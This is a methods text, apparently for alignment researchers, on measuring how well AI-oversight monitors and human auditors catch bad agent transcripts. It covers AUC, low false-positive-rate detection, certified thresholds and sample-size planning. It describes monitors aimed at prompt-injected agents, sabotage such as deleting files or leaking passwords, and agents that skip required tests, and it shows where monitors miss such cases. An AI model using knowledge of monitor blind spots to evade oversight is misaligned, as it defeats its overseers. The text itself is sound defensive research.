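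A team that can review about 1,000 alarms per 100,000 transcripts has to keep its false positive rate near 1% or below. AUC gives 99% of its weight to higher rates, which this team would never use. Two monitors with the same AUC can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to the team. Suppose one monitor identifies 20% of bad transcripts with certainty and scores the rest at random, while another is slightly better than chance on all of them. Both could have an AUC of 0.60. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first would catch 21% of bad transcripts, and the second, if its scores are bell-shaped, would catch about 2%.

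For this reason, *PSA*, a post for alignment researchers, asks anyone presenting a misalignment detector to report its true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. It also asks for ROC curves on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low end.

### A high AUC with a low detection rate

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested how well monitors with a high AUC work as alarms. One test used the data from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The best monitor combined a probe with a classifier that used only the words of the input, and its AUC was 0.957. It caught 64% of the high-stakes inputs with a threshold certified to keep the false positive rate within 5%, and 74% with one certified for 10%.

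To certify a threshold, Gao set aside benign cases not used in training and ranked them by the monitor's score. The strictest threshold this allows is the highest of these scores, with an alarm raised only above it. If more than 5% of all benign cases would score above that threshold, every set-aside case came from the lower-scoring 95% or less. With 59 cases, the chance of this is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 benign cases are just enough to say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 5%.

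With more benign cases, the threshold can drop to the second-highest score, the third-highest and so on, which lets the monitor catch more bad cases. The share of benign cases that score above the r-th highest of m scores follows a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1. Gao chose the largest r for which the 95th percentile of this distribution was within the limit.

Even with the strictest threshold, limiting the false alarm rate to 10% requires at least 29 benign cases, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. The guarantee also assumes that the set-aside cases are independent and come from the same source as the cases the monitor will be used on.

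The combined monitor's results in all four tests were:

| What the monitor predicts | AUC | Caught at the 5% limit (actual false positive rate) | Caught at the 10% limit (actual false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |
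| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first test, the monitor's 64% detection rate came at a false positive rate of 0.7%, not 5%. Gao had only 69 benign cases for setting the threshold, so it had to be the highest score among them. A monitor with the same AUC and bell-shaped score distributions would detect about 78% at a false positive rate of 5%. Some of the missed detections therefore result from certifying a threshold with so few benign cases.

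The same test shows that detection at a low false alarm rate can improve with little change in AUC. The classifier that saw only words had an AUC of 0.940, 0.017 lower than the combined monitor's. But at the 5% limit it caught 38% of the high-stakes inputs, 26 percentage points fewer than the combined monitor (95% interval 15 to 43). At the 10% limit the difference was 8 points, and its interval included zero.

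The third test used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent reads a tool result containing a planted instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted a false alarm if any of the harmless attempts set off the monitor. Under this rule, ten independent attempts with a 5% false positive rate each would produce a false alarm in 40% of cases.

Gao certified the AgentDojo thresholds for whole cases, but the false positive rate at the 10% limit reached 20%. For a probe alone it was 19%. Chance would produce a rate that high only about 0.2% of the time, so the test cases were evidently unlike the ones used to set the threshold. Another version of the probe had an AUC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt.

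In the last test, Gao had 23 independent benign groups, too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false positive rate. The monitor raised no alarms, but Gao does not count its false positive rate of zero as a success. None of the four monitors met Gao's standard for a valid alarm, which included catching 80% of bad cases at both limits. Gao doesn't conclude that probes fail in general, and the first two tests show that they can add a lot at low false positive rates.

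### Why AUC is still useful

The main argument for AUC is that it uses every case. In a study with 200 benign transcripts, a 1% false positive rate means flagging two of them, so the threshold depends only on the two highest benign scores. If a researcher sets it at the second-highest, the false positive rate on new benign transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. The ROC curve is usually steep at low false positive rates, so a small error in the threshold can change the true positive rate a lot.

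Suppose two monitors have bell-shaped scores and AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97. At a false positive rate of 1%, they catch 50% and 63% of bad transcripts. With 200 bad and 200 benign transcripts, and treating the monitors' errors as independent, the gap in AUC is about 1.4 standard errors. The gap in true positive rate is much larger, at 13 percentage points compared with 2, but only 0.9 standard errors. To detect it as reliably as the gap in AUC, the researchers would need two to three times as many transcripts.

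This advantage depends on the ROC curves having similar shapes. If one monitor is better at low false alarm rates and worse elsewhere, AUC is still precise, but it doesn't measure what the team needs.

The obvious remedy is to add benign transcripts. A monitor can score 10,000 of them cheaply, but an auditor can't read that many. If each auditor reads 200 benign transcripts, researchers can't measure what auditors would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%, however skilled they are. Researchers could reasonably choose between monitors by their detection at 0.1% and still compare monitors with people by AUC or by detection at a higher false positive rate.

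### Partial AUC and expected utility

*Partial AUC* is a compromise between AUC and detection at a single threshold. It is the area under part of the ROC curve, for instance between false positive rates of 0 and 0.1. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate over that range. For this range, the average is 0.05 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a perfect reader.

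Chakraborty's objection in *Standalone CAD* is that the result of a partial measure can depend on where the researcher draws the line. In the data on nine radiologists and a detection program, the measure was the share of cancers that each reader both flagged and located:

| False positive rate | Radiologists | Program | Gap (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.04 (−0.16 to 0.24) | 0.67 |
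| 20% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.23) | 0.042 |
| 100% (no threshold) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.21) | 0.041 |

A researcher who tried all three could choose whether to report a difference. Mallett and colleagues make a similar objection to partial AUC and add that a range is hard to justify when readers have different false positive rates.

The three results don't contradict each other, since the interval at 5% contains both of the other gaps. Readers can also differ at one false alarm rate and not at another, so a team that will work at 1% should want the result at 1%. Choosing the rate before seeing the scores prevents cherry-picking. Using the three rates in *PSA* would also prevent it if everyone adopted them, although researchers who test all three should allow for multiple comparisons.

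A third option is to weigh false alarms against missed cases. Smith and Hillis include a measure called *expected utility*, which Abbey and colleagues proposed in 2013:

EU = max over FPR of (TPR − β × FPR)

The formula takes the best point on a reader's ROC curve, where β is the penalty for false alarms:

β = [(1 − π)/π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed bad case)

The reader of six transcripts in the first section could flag either one bad case and no benign ones, or all three bad cases and one of the three benign ones. With β at 1, the first option is worth 0.33 and the second is worth 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, so the second is better. With β at 3, the first is still worth 0.33 but the second is worth 0.

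The relative harm of false positives and missed cases is hard to set, but people can sometimes state it. Mallett and colleagues cite a survey in which women would accept 500 false positives in breast screening to find one more cancer. At the Danish rate of 0.8%, this preference gives a β of about 0.24. If bad cases were one in 1,000, it would give a β of about 2.

Expected utility assumes that each reader uses the best threshold, and choosing that threshold on the test data inflates every reader's measured utility. With β at 1, a reader who guesses has a true expected utility of 0, but with 50 bad and 50 benign cases the measured value would average about 0.12. Setting the threshold on separate data removes this bias.

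The software by Smith and Hillis can replace AUC in the Obuchowski-Rockette test with partial AUC, with the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, or with expected utility. But the jackknife is less dependable for the second of these, because leaving out a benign case rarely shifts the threshold unless that case is one of the highest-scoring. Researchers should check the planned test by simulation first.

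### Auditors who answer only yes or no

An auditor who answers only yes or no has one true positive rate and one false positive rate, which make a single point on the ROC plot, while the monitor has a whole curve. If the point lies above the curve, the auditor catches more bad cases than the monitor would at the same false positive rate.

With several auditors, researchers often average the true and false positive rates and plot the result as a single point. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, explain that this makes people look worse than they are. A typical ROC curve bows upward, so the average of two points on it lies below it. Suppose two auditors are equally skilled and share a curve with an AUC of 0.90. The cautious one flags 2% of benign cases and 40% of bad ones, and the other flags 40% of benign cases and 94% of bad ones. On average they flag 21% of benign cases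 and 67% of bad ones, but their shared curve reaches 84% at a false positive rate of 21%. A monitor with an AUC of 0.85 would catch about 75% of bad cases at that rate and seem to beat the average auditor, even though it is worse than both.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a review in which at least 70% of papers comparing people with medical AI used averages of this kind. They propose a method from meta-analysis instead, treating each reader as a separate study and fitting a summary ROC curve to all the readers' points. When they applied it to a well-known test of skin cancer detection, the 22 dermatologists had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI system. In a pneumonia study that had reported a significant advantage for AI, the AI's AUC was 0.77 and the four radiologists' was 0.73 (interval 0.66 to 0.83).

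These reanalyses are approximate because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the points off published graphs. The shape of a summary curve is also a guess wherever there are no readers. Meta-analysis normally assumes that each study has different patients, but the readers in a factorial study all read the same ones. The intervals can therefore leave out the chance error that all the readers share, which Cov2 measures in the Obuchowski-Rockette model.

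For oversight, researchers could instead find the monitor's true positive rate at each auditor's own false positive rate, subtract it from the auditor's true positive rate, and average the differences. This avoids both the average point and the fitted curve. They could estimate the uncertainty with the jackknife, as when subtracting AUCs, and the same warning about low false positive rates applies.

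### Choosing a threshold to match people

Researchers can also turn the monitor into a yes-or-no reader by giving it a threshold. Kühl and colleagues did this with a commercial AI system that scores mammograms from 0 to 100. They chose one threshold to match the first readers' true positive rate and another to match their false positive rate:

| | First readers | AI, threshold 79.75 | AI, threshold 80.99 |
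|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 63.5% | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Share of flags that were cancers | 18.7% | 17.5% | 18.4% |

At the higher threshold, the AI system did not differ significantly from the first readers on any measure, but at the lower one it flagged significantly more healthy cases. Lowering the threshold by just over one point therefore changed the finding from no significant difference to worse performance. The difference was about 500 extra false alarms among a quarter of a million mammograms, which was statistically significant because the sample was so large.

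Kühl and colleagues acknowledge that they set both thresholds on the test mammograms, and that thresholds fixed in advance would have been more objective. A hospital would have to choose its threshold before seeing new patients, and the false positive rate could then drift, as it did in Gao's AgentDojo test. Matching the AI system to people on one rate also makes them nearly equal on that rate, so only the other rate can be used to compare them.

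Two readers with equal rates can catch different cases. The AI system and the first readers disagreed on 23% of the cancers. At the higher threshold, the system flagged 117 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, while the first readers flagged 39, but the system flagged fewer of the cancers found through screening. If a monitor and an auditor differ this much, using both could catch more than either alone, but would also raise more false alarms.

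### Whether people can give useful scores

Asking auditors for graded scores gives each one an ROC curve, but people don't always use a scale as the analysis requires. Mallett and colleagues describe ten radiologists who read colon scans from 107 patients with and without detection software. Without the software, a typical radiologist had false positives in only two patients. With so few false positives, the ROC curve has data only at its far left, and the fitting method has to extrapolate the rest. One radiologist had an AUC of 0.74 by counting pairs, and 0.92 or 0.95 with two curve-fitting methods.

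The fitted AUC could even rise when a reader's scores got worse. Mallett and colleagues raised one radiologist's scores for two healthy patients from 40 and 50 to 70, and the fitted AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96. An AUC computed by counting pairs can never rise when healthy patients are given more suspicious scores.

This affected conclusions about the software. Using it, three radiologists flagged 13 to 22 percentage points more of the patients with polyps and 4 to 15 points more of the healthy ones, but their AUCs fell. Mallett and colleagues argue for comparing true and false positive rates from the radiologists' ordinary decisions instead of AUCs. Defenders of AUC reply that flagging more of both groups may only mean that the radiologists lowered their threshold. Mallett and colleagues answer that this still matters to patients if it leads to more correct diagnoses.

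Their paper features five of the ten radiologists, chosen to illustrate the problems. The worst problems come from curve fitting, which the empirical AUC avoids. The critique applies less to a monitor that scores every transcript.

It makes sense to have auditors score every transcript, including those that seem harmless, and decide separately whether to raise an alarm. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* collected both a score and a decision from every reader for every case. The scores measure how well readers rank cases, and the decisions show what they would do in practice.

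### Flagging more without judging better

A true positive rate means little without the false positive rate from the same study. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, show this for monitors that approve an agent's planned actions before it carries them out. They took correct plans for retail customer service and for AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several apps, and changed one action to make a faulty twin of each. Six language models then judged the plans in stretches of one to eight actions, always ending with the action that differed. Llama 3.3 70B gave these results in retail:

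| Actions reviewed together | Faulty plans rejected | Correct plans rejected | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 |

The model was rejecting nearly everything by the time it reviewed eight actions, so longer reviews appear to work better if you look only at the second column. The third column is imprecise because there were only 31 correct retail plans, but all six models did best with one or two actions in both settings.

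The difference in the last column is the utility of the model's decisions when β is 1. If faulty actions are rare, β may be much higher. When β exceeds about 4, even the best row in the table has lower utility than approving every plan.

A model could reject more plans because its threshold has shifted or because it has become worse at telling good plans from bad ones. To distinguish the two, Han and colleagues asked the models for a probability of error instead of a verdict and computed the AUC. When the number of actions rose from two to eight, the AUC fell for all six models in retail, so they had become worse at telling good plans from bad ones. In AppWorld it fell for the smallest model, but the other five showed no clear change, which fits a shifted threshold. However, resetting the threshold on separate data recovered only 5% to 50% of the lost performance for the three models with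 public weights.

This was largely because longer stretches contained more actions that the agent hadn't yet carried out, so the model couldn't see their results. When Han and colleagues supplied the results of the earlier actions in retail, Llama rejected 29% of the correct eight-action plans instead of 94%. The finding therefore applies to approving plans in advance, and is weak evidence about auditors or monitors reading finished transcripts that include all the results.

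### Naming the bad step

AUC gives full credit for a high score on a bad transcript even if the reader was suspicious of the wrong step. The same problem occurs in radiology when a reader flags a mammogram because of a harmless spot and misses the cancer. *Localisation ROC* (LROC) analysis deals with this by asking the reader for an overall score and the location of the most suspicious region. A bad case counts as a success only if the score reaches the threshold and the location is close enough to the real problem. Any benign case that reaches the threshold is a false positive, whatever location the reader gives.

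In Chakraborty's mammography data, the radiologists' advantage over the detection program was not significant when measured by AUC (0.03, p = 0.32), but it was when measured by the share of cancers located at any score (0.11, p = 0.041). Chakraborty attributes this to the greater statistical power of using location. The advantage more than tripled, which outweighed an increase in the standard error from about 0.03 to about 0.05. Under AUC, the program had apparently received credit for high scores on mammograms where it marked the wrong place.

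The measure with p = 0.041 has no threshold, so it doesn't use the healthy mammograms or penalise false alarms. The version at a false positive rate of 20% does penalise false alarms, and it gave almost the same p-value.

In an oversight study, the location could be the step where an agent deletes a file or leaks a password. A reviewer who gets an alarm about a transcript with hundreds of steps needs to know where to look. A prompted monitor can return a step number along with its score, and a probe that scores each step can report the highest-scoring one. A monitor would gain little by guessing, since a random choice among 100 steps is right 1% of the time.

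Researchers need reference labels for steps as well as transcripts, and they have to decide in advance how close a reader's chosen step must be to the labelled one to count as correct. If sabotage is spread over several steps, they could accept any of them, or use *free-response ROC* (FROC) analysis, which lets a reader mark and score several locations. The sample size program by Hillis and Schartz accepts both LROC and FROC measures. Neither method suits an omission, such as an agent that never runs the tests it was told to run, because there may be no single bad step to name.

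## Planning the number of readers and cases

After choosing a measure, researchers must decide how many readers and cases to use. A study's *power* is its chance of finding a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power.

Many studies are probably too small to have adequate power. According to Hillis, a typical radiology study has 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 without it. If the variances are like those in the study of aortic tears, six readers and 100 cases give a power of only about 63% to detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC. That difference is realistic, since the average change in AUC was 0.051 in the 51 studies reviewed in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*. In 16 of those studies, researchers presented a non-significant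 change as a sign that the two conditions were equivalent, but a non-significant result from a small study can't show that.

Planning a study takes five steps:

1. Choose the smallest difference in AUC worth detecting.
2. Get values for the variances and covariances from a pilot study, an earlier study or an educated guess.
3. Pick a trial number of readers and cases, and calculate the noncentrality parameter and the degrees of freedom.
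4. Convert these two numbers into power.
5. If the power is too low, change the number of readers or cases and repeat.

### The smallest difference worth detecting

A monitoring team can judge a difference in AUC more easily when it is expressed as a change in the share of bad transcripts caught. If scores are bell-shaped, raising an auditor's AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 raises that share from about 32% to 43% at a 5% false positive rate. A team might consider that improvement worth paying for, but not a rise of 0.01 in AUC.

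Hillis and Schartz recommend starting with the smallest difference that matters in practice and checking whether the budget covers a study large enough to detect it. If it doesn't, researchers can plan for a larger difference or accept less power, but they should know that the study may then miss a difference that matters. For example, if 0.03 would matter but the budget only allows a study with 80% power to detect 0.05, the study could easily miss a difference of 0.03 or 0.04.

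Some researchers instead plan around the difference they saw in a pilot study. In *Chapter 11 Sample size estimation*, Chakraborty considers both the observed difference and a "best-case" scenario, which adds two standard errors to it. For the aortic study, the best case would be about 0.088. A study with 80% power to detect 0.088 would have about 35% power to detect 0.05, so the best case is a poor basis for planning.

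A pilot study is more useful for showing which differences are plausible. The aortic study's 95% interval ran from just below zero to 0.088, so a difference of 0.05 is still possible. If the upper limit had been 0.04 and only differences of 0.05 or more mattered, Hillis and Schartz would see no reason to run another study.

### From variances to power

For a factorial design with two conditions, Hillis and Schartz give the noncentrality parameter, λ, in their equation 29:

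λ = (r × d² / 2) / [V + Var − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

Their equation 30 gives the degrees of freedom, which simplify with two conditions to:

df₂ = (r − 1) × [V + Var − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]² / [V + Var − Cov1 − Cov2 + Cov3]²

The terms are:

- r is the number of readers, and d is the true difference in AUC that the study should detect.
- V is the variance of the reader-specific effect, which the software calls Var(T*R). It is large if the condition helps some readers much more than others.
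- Var − Cov1 is the part of a reader's chance error that remains after comparing the same reader's AUCs on the same cases.
- (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3) is the luck that readers share within one condition but not across both. It grows with the number of readers, so each extra reader helps less than the one before.

Multiplying the denominator of λ by 2/r gives the variance of the average gap. λ is therefore the square of the ratio of d to the gap's standard error, so a λ of 9 means the true difference, d, is three standard errors. The denominator of df₂ is the square of the expected value of MS(T×R).

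Neither formula contains the variance in readers' general skill. As Chakraborty explains, a skilled reader does well under both conditions, so general skill cancels out of the difference.

Power is the chance that the F-statistic exceeds its critical value when the true difference is d. In the statistical language R, `1 - pf(qf(0.95, 1, df2), 1, df2, ncp = lambda)` calculates the power of a test at the 5% level.

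If the pilot study had c* cases and the new study will have c, researchers multiply Var and the three covariances by c*/c but leave V unchanged, because a condition's true benefit to a reader doesn't depend on how many cases the reader sees. Hillis, Smith and Chen checked this with a model fitted to the aortic data. Doubling the cases halved the error variance, from 0.00079 to 0.00039, while V stayed at 0.00021 and the error correlations changed by less than 1%.

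Hillis and Schartz work through a study with seven readers, 148 cases and a difference of 0.05, using the aortic study's empirical AUCs:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator of λ | 7 × 0.05² / 2 | 0.00875 |
| Scaling for cases | 114 / 148 | 0.770 |
| Denominator of λ | 0.00020 + 0.770 × (0.00046 + 6 × 0.000105) | 0.00104 |
| λ | 0.00875 / 0.00104 | 8.44 |
| Degrees of freedom | From equation 30 | 29.1 |
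| Critical value of F | 5% level | 4.18 |
| Power | | 0.80 |

### How many cases the aortic study implies

With the same variances, the number of cases needed for 80% power to detect 0.05 falls quickly at first as readers are added, and then more slowly:

| Readers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 7 | 148 |
| 8 | 134 |

The program by Hillis and Schartz stopped its search at 2,000 cases, but with three readers, no number of cases would give enough power. Adding cases shrinks the error terms towards zero but leaves V unchanged, so with about two degrees of freedom, power levels off at roughly 0.6.

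These totals assume the same mix of cases as the aortic study, so the 213 cases for five readers would include 84 with a tear and 129 without.

A study that generalizes only to new readers or only to new cases needs fewer cases than one that generalizes to both. With five readers, it needs 126 cases if the readers are fixed, because the calculation leaves out V, and 166 if the cases are fixed. The number of cases still matters when they are fixed because a reader's inconsistency averages out over more cases. Without repeated readings, Hillis and Schartz have to use an upper limit for that inconsistency, so 166 is probably too high.

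Treating the cases as fixed raises power less here than treating the readers as fixed, because it leaves only four degrees of freedom. With seven readers and 148 cases, treating the cases as fixed raises power more, to 0.945 compared with 0.899 when the readers are fixed.

### How far to trust a pilot study

A pilot study is a good guide only if it resembles the main study. Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum, in *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods* (2011), say the two should have comparable conditions, reader expertise and case selection. In AI oversight, a pilot in which the company's own researchers read obvious sabotage would be a poor guide to a study in which contractors read subtle sabotage.

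Even a well-matched pilot gives a rough estimate of V, because it usually has few readers. With five readers and two conditions, the 95% interval for the expected value of MS(T×R) runs from about 0.4 to 8 times the observed value. The estimate of V can even be negative, because it is the difference between two noisy numbers.

This happened in the 2011 paper, which analysed the aortic data with fitted ROC curves instead of empirical AUCs. A variance can't be negative, so the researchers could enter zero or a small positive value. They tried both:

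| Readers | Cases needed if V is 0 | Cases needed if V is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 559 | 1,898 |
| 5 | 266 | 330 |
| 10 | 162 | 174 |

A V of 0.0001 is small, since the true benefits from the condition then differ by less than 0.04 for about 95% of pairs of readers. Yet it more than triples the number of cases needed with three readers, while it adds 12 cases with ten. Having more readers therefore also makes a study less sensitive to a bad guess about V. If the pilot estimate is zero or negative, entering a plausible positive value is safer.

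The mix of cases also affects how many are needed. With five readers and V at 0.0001, *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods* reports that the study would need 220 cases instead of 330 if half of them had a tear. This figure comes from averaging results over ten data sets built by resampling the patients with tears. The error variance ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0012 across the ten, so the figure of 220 is uncertain. A standard formula for the error variance predicts a reduction of only about 12% from balancing the groups.

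### Inputs without a pilot study

That standard formula comes from Obuchowski, and researchers can use it when they have no data at all:

Var = 0.0099 × e^(−a²/2) × [(5a² + 8) + (a² + 8)/R] / n₁

Here n₁ is the number of bad cases, R is the number of benign cases for each bad one, and a is √2 times the inverse normal of the AUC averaged over the two conditions. The inverse normal of 0.80, for example, is 0.84, because 80% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.84. A lower AUC gives a larger error variance, so a cautious researcher assumes a low AUC. For the aortic study, the formula gives an error variance of 0.00109, which is 36% above the estimate from the data and would lead to a larger study than necessary.

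For V, researchers can ask how much the true benefit might vary between readers. The middle 95% of readers' true gaps span a range of 3.92 × √(2V), which gives these values:

| Range of the middle 95% of true gaps | V |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| 0.04 | 0.00005 |
| 0.06 | 0.00012 |
| 0.10 | 0.00033 |
| 0.15 | 0.00073 |

If a monitor helps auditors by 0.05 on average, but some gain nothing and others gain 0.10, the range is 0.10 and V is 0.00033.

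Correlations are easier to guess than covariances because they hardly change with the number of cases. The formulas use r₁ = Cov1/Var and r₂ − r₃ = (Cov2 − Cov3)/Var. It is safer to guess low for r₁ and high for r₂ − r₃. Hillis and Schartz cite 20 radiology studies by Rockette and colleagues in which r₁ ranged from 0.35 to 0.59 and r₂ − r₃ from −0.02 to 0.01. But those 20 studies drew on only two original ones, with the same 529 cases and two groups of six readers. In the aortic study, r₂ − r₃ was 0.13, far above that range.

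Hillis and Schartz use such guesses to plan a study of experienced radiologists and two similar kinds of scan. They assume an AUC of 0.85, a V of 0.0001, an r₁ of 0.35 and an r₂ − r₃ of 0.05. With six readers, the study would need 172 cases for 80% power to detect an AUC difference of 0.06.

### An illustrative plan for auditors with a monitor's help

Suppose a company wants to know whether a monitor's warnings help its auditors, and every auditor will read every transcript with and without the warnings. The company assumes an average AUC of 0.80 and equal numbers of bad and benign transcripts, and wants to detect a difference of 0.05. Auditors probably differ more than experienced radiologists in how they use a new tool, so the company sets V at 0.00033. It keeps r₁ at 0.35 and r₂ − r₃ at 0.05. All of these inputs are illustrative guesses, not measurements from oversight studies.

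With 100 bad and 100 benign transcripts, Obuchowski's formula gives an error variance of 0.00119. For six auditors, the denominator of λ is:

0.00033 + 0.65 × 0.00119 + 5 × 0.05 × 0.00119 = 0.0014

The numerator is 6 × 0.05² / 2, or 0.0075, so λ is 5.3. With nine degrees of freedom, the power is 0.54, and the company would be little better than even to detect a monitor that really helps. Doubling the budget would allow twice as many transcripts, twice as many auditors or something in between:

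| Auditors | Transcripts | Total readings | Standard error of the gap | Degrees of freedom | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 2,400 | 0.022 | 9 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 400 | 4,800 | 0.017 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 300 | 4,800 | 0.017 | 14 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 200 | 4,800 | 0.017 | 31 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 100 | 4,800 | 0.020 | 159 | 0.72 |

For the same 4,800 readings, a design with 12 auditors and 200 transcripts is better than one with six auditors and 400 transcripts. The standard errors are almost the same, so the advantage comes from the degrees of freedom. Six auditors give a poor estimate of how much auditors vary, so the test requires a gap of 2.3 standard errors instead of 2.0. But adding auditors at the expense of transcripts eventually makes the design worse, as the last row shows.

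Each auditor in the larger group also has less to read. At half an hour per transcript, each of 12 auditors would spend 200 hours reading, compared with 400 hours for each of six. But the company would have to recruit and train six more people.

The mammography study from Singapore shows how much the number of readers can matter. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), nine junior and four senior residents read the same 500 mammograms with and without AI assistance. The juniors' AUC rose by 0.008 (95% interval −0.011 to 0.027). The seniors' rose by 0.027, but their interval was about twice as wide (−0.014 to 0.068). Goh and colleagues justified the study's size by calculating how precisely it would measure a single reader's AUC. That calculation doesn't give the power to detect an effect of AI assistance, which the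 study was meant to measure.

Adding auditors doesn't always raise power more than adding transcripts, however. If r₂ − r₃ were 0.13, as in the aortic study, six auditors with 400 transcripts would have a power of 0.68, and 12 auditors with 200 transcripts would have 0.63. The error that auditors share because they read the same transcripts would then be the larger problem, and only more transcripts reduce it.

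This could easily happen in oversight, because all the assisted auditors see warnings from the same monitor. The company should therefore try several values of r₂ − r₃ before deciding how to spend its budget. A small pilot with the real monitor would be even better.

If the scores will be coarse, researchers can also check a plan by simulation. Hillis, Smith and Chen simulated continuous ratings that resembled the aortic data, then converted them to a five-point scale. The error variance rose by 8%, V fell by 8%, and both AUCs fell slightly, so coarse scores didn't change the planning inputs much in that example.

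### An illustrative plan for one monitor against auditors

Planning a comparison of one monitor with a group of auditors starts from the squared standard error of the subtraction method. Scaled from a pilot with 200 cases to a study with c, it is:

SE² = [σ²(R) + (200/c) × (Var − Cov2)] / J + (200/c) × Cov2

J is the number of human readers, and Var and Cov2 refer to the differences between human and machine AUCs. In Chakraborty's mammography data, Cov2 is 0.000924 and Var − Cov2 is 0.000476. Subtracting Var − Cov2 from MS(R) gives a reader variance σ²(R) of 0.000402. Applying these values to AI oversight is only illustrative, because nobody knows whether auditors and monitors vary like radiologists and a detection program.

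For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 for power. Detecting a difference of 0.03 therefore requires a standard error of about 0.0107. A study with nine readers would need roughly 2,800 cases, or closer to 3,000 after allowing for the limited degrees of freedom. With twenty readers, it would need about 2,000. Even with unlimited readers, it would need 1,600 because of the monitor's sampling error.

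Entering MS(R), which is 0.000878, as σ²(R) by mistake would raise the requirement for nine readers from 2,800 cases to more than 10,000.

If 20 auditors each read the same 2,000 transcripts, the study would need 40,000 readings, which few companies could afford. Giving each auditor separate transcripts is far cheaper. The variance of the average difference is then [σ²(R) + (200/b) × Var] / J, where b is the number of transcripts per auditor. With 20 auditors, b has to be about 170. The study would need 3,400 transcripts instead of 2,000, but only 3,400 human readings instead of 40,000. At half an hour per transcript, each auditor could finish in about 85 hours.

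For a claim about a training recipe, researchers also have to plan the number of retrainings. If a probe's AUC varies across retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.023, as the tissue-slide classifiers' AUC did, four retrainings would leave more uncertainty than is acceptable for the whole study, even with unlimited auditors and transcripts.

### Planning to show that a monitor is no worse

In a noninferiority study, the difference entered in the formulas is the noninferiority margin plus the monitor's expected advantage, which is negative if the monitor is expected to be worse. The significance test is one-sided at the 2.5% level, which corresponds to the usual 95% interval. In Hillis and Schartz's example, a new test is truly better by 0.02 and the margin is 0.03. The sum is 0.05, so the study needs as many readers and cases as one designed to detect a difference of 0.05.

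The required size depends heavily on how good the monitor really is. With nine readers, Chakraborty's variances and a margin of 0.05, the approximate requirements are:

| True AUC of the monitor compared with the readers | Difference to enter | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 higher | 0.07 | 340 |
| Equal | 0.05 | 710 |
| 0.02 lower | 0.03 | 2,800 |

Researchers often assume that the monitor and the human auditors perform equally well, which is optimistic if the monitor is a cheap replacement. A monitor that is worse by 0.02 is within the margin, but a study with 710 cases would probably fail to show that it is.

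### Counting tasks as well as transcripts

All of these calculations assume that cases are independent, so researchers also have to plan the number of tasks.

The plan with 12 auditors and 200 transcripts had a power of 0.81, but the power is lower if the monitor's true benefit varies between tasks. If the benefit varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the transcripts come from 20 tasks, this adds 0.05²/20, or 0.000125, to a variance of 0.00029, and the power falls to about two thirds. If the transcripts came from 100 tasks, with one bad and one benign transcript each, the power would be about 0.77.

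If the variances come from a pilot study whose jackknife left out whole tasks, researchers should scale them by the number of tasks rather than transcripts, and keep the number of transcripts per task the same as in the pilot. A pilot with four or five tasks will give very noisy variance estimates.

### Publishing the variances

Researchers planning an oversight study have to borrow numbers from radiology or guess, and the examples above show how much depends on those guesses. Hillis and Schartz complain that published studies in their own field also rarely list the estimates that others would need.

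Such estimates also need checking. In the collection by Rockette and colleagues, 14 of the 20 published values of V are above 0.125, which is impossible if every reader's true AUC is between 0.5 and 1. Hillis and Schartz suspect that the researchers forgot to divide by the number of cases, 529. Dividing gives values between 0.00013 and 0.00087, which are typical for radiology.

A study comparing auditors with and without help should report V, the error variance and all three covariances, along with the numbers of bad cases, benign cases and tasks used to estimate them. A study comparing a monitor with auditors should report MS(R), Var and Cov2 for the differences, and how much the monitor's AUC varies between runs. Individual readers' AUCs aren't enough, because calculating the covariances requires the score each reader gave each case. In the review, 13 of the 51 radiology studies didn't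 report even those AUCs, only averages over readers.

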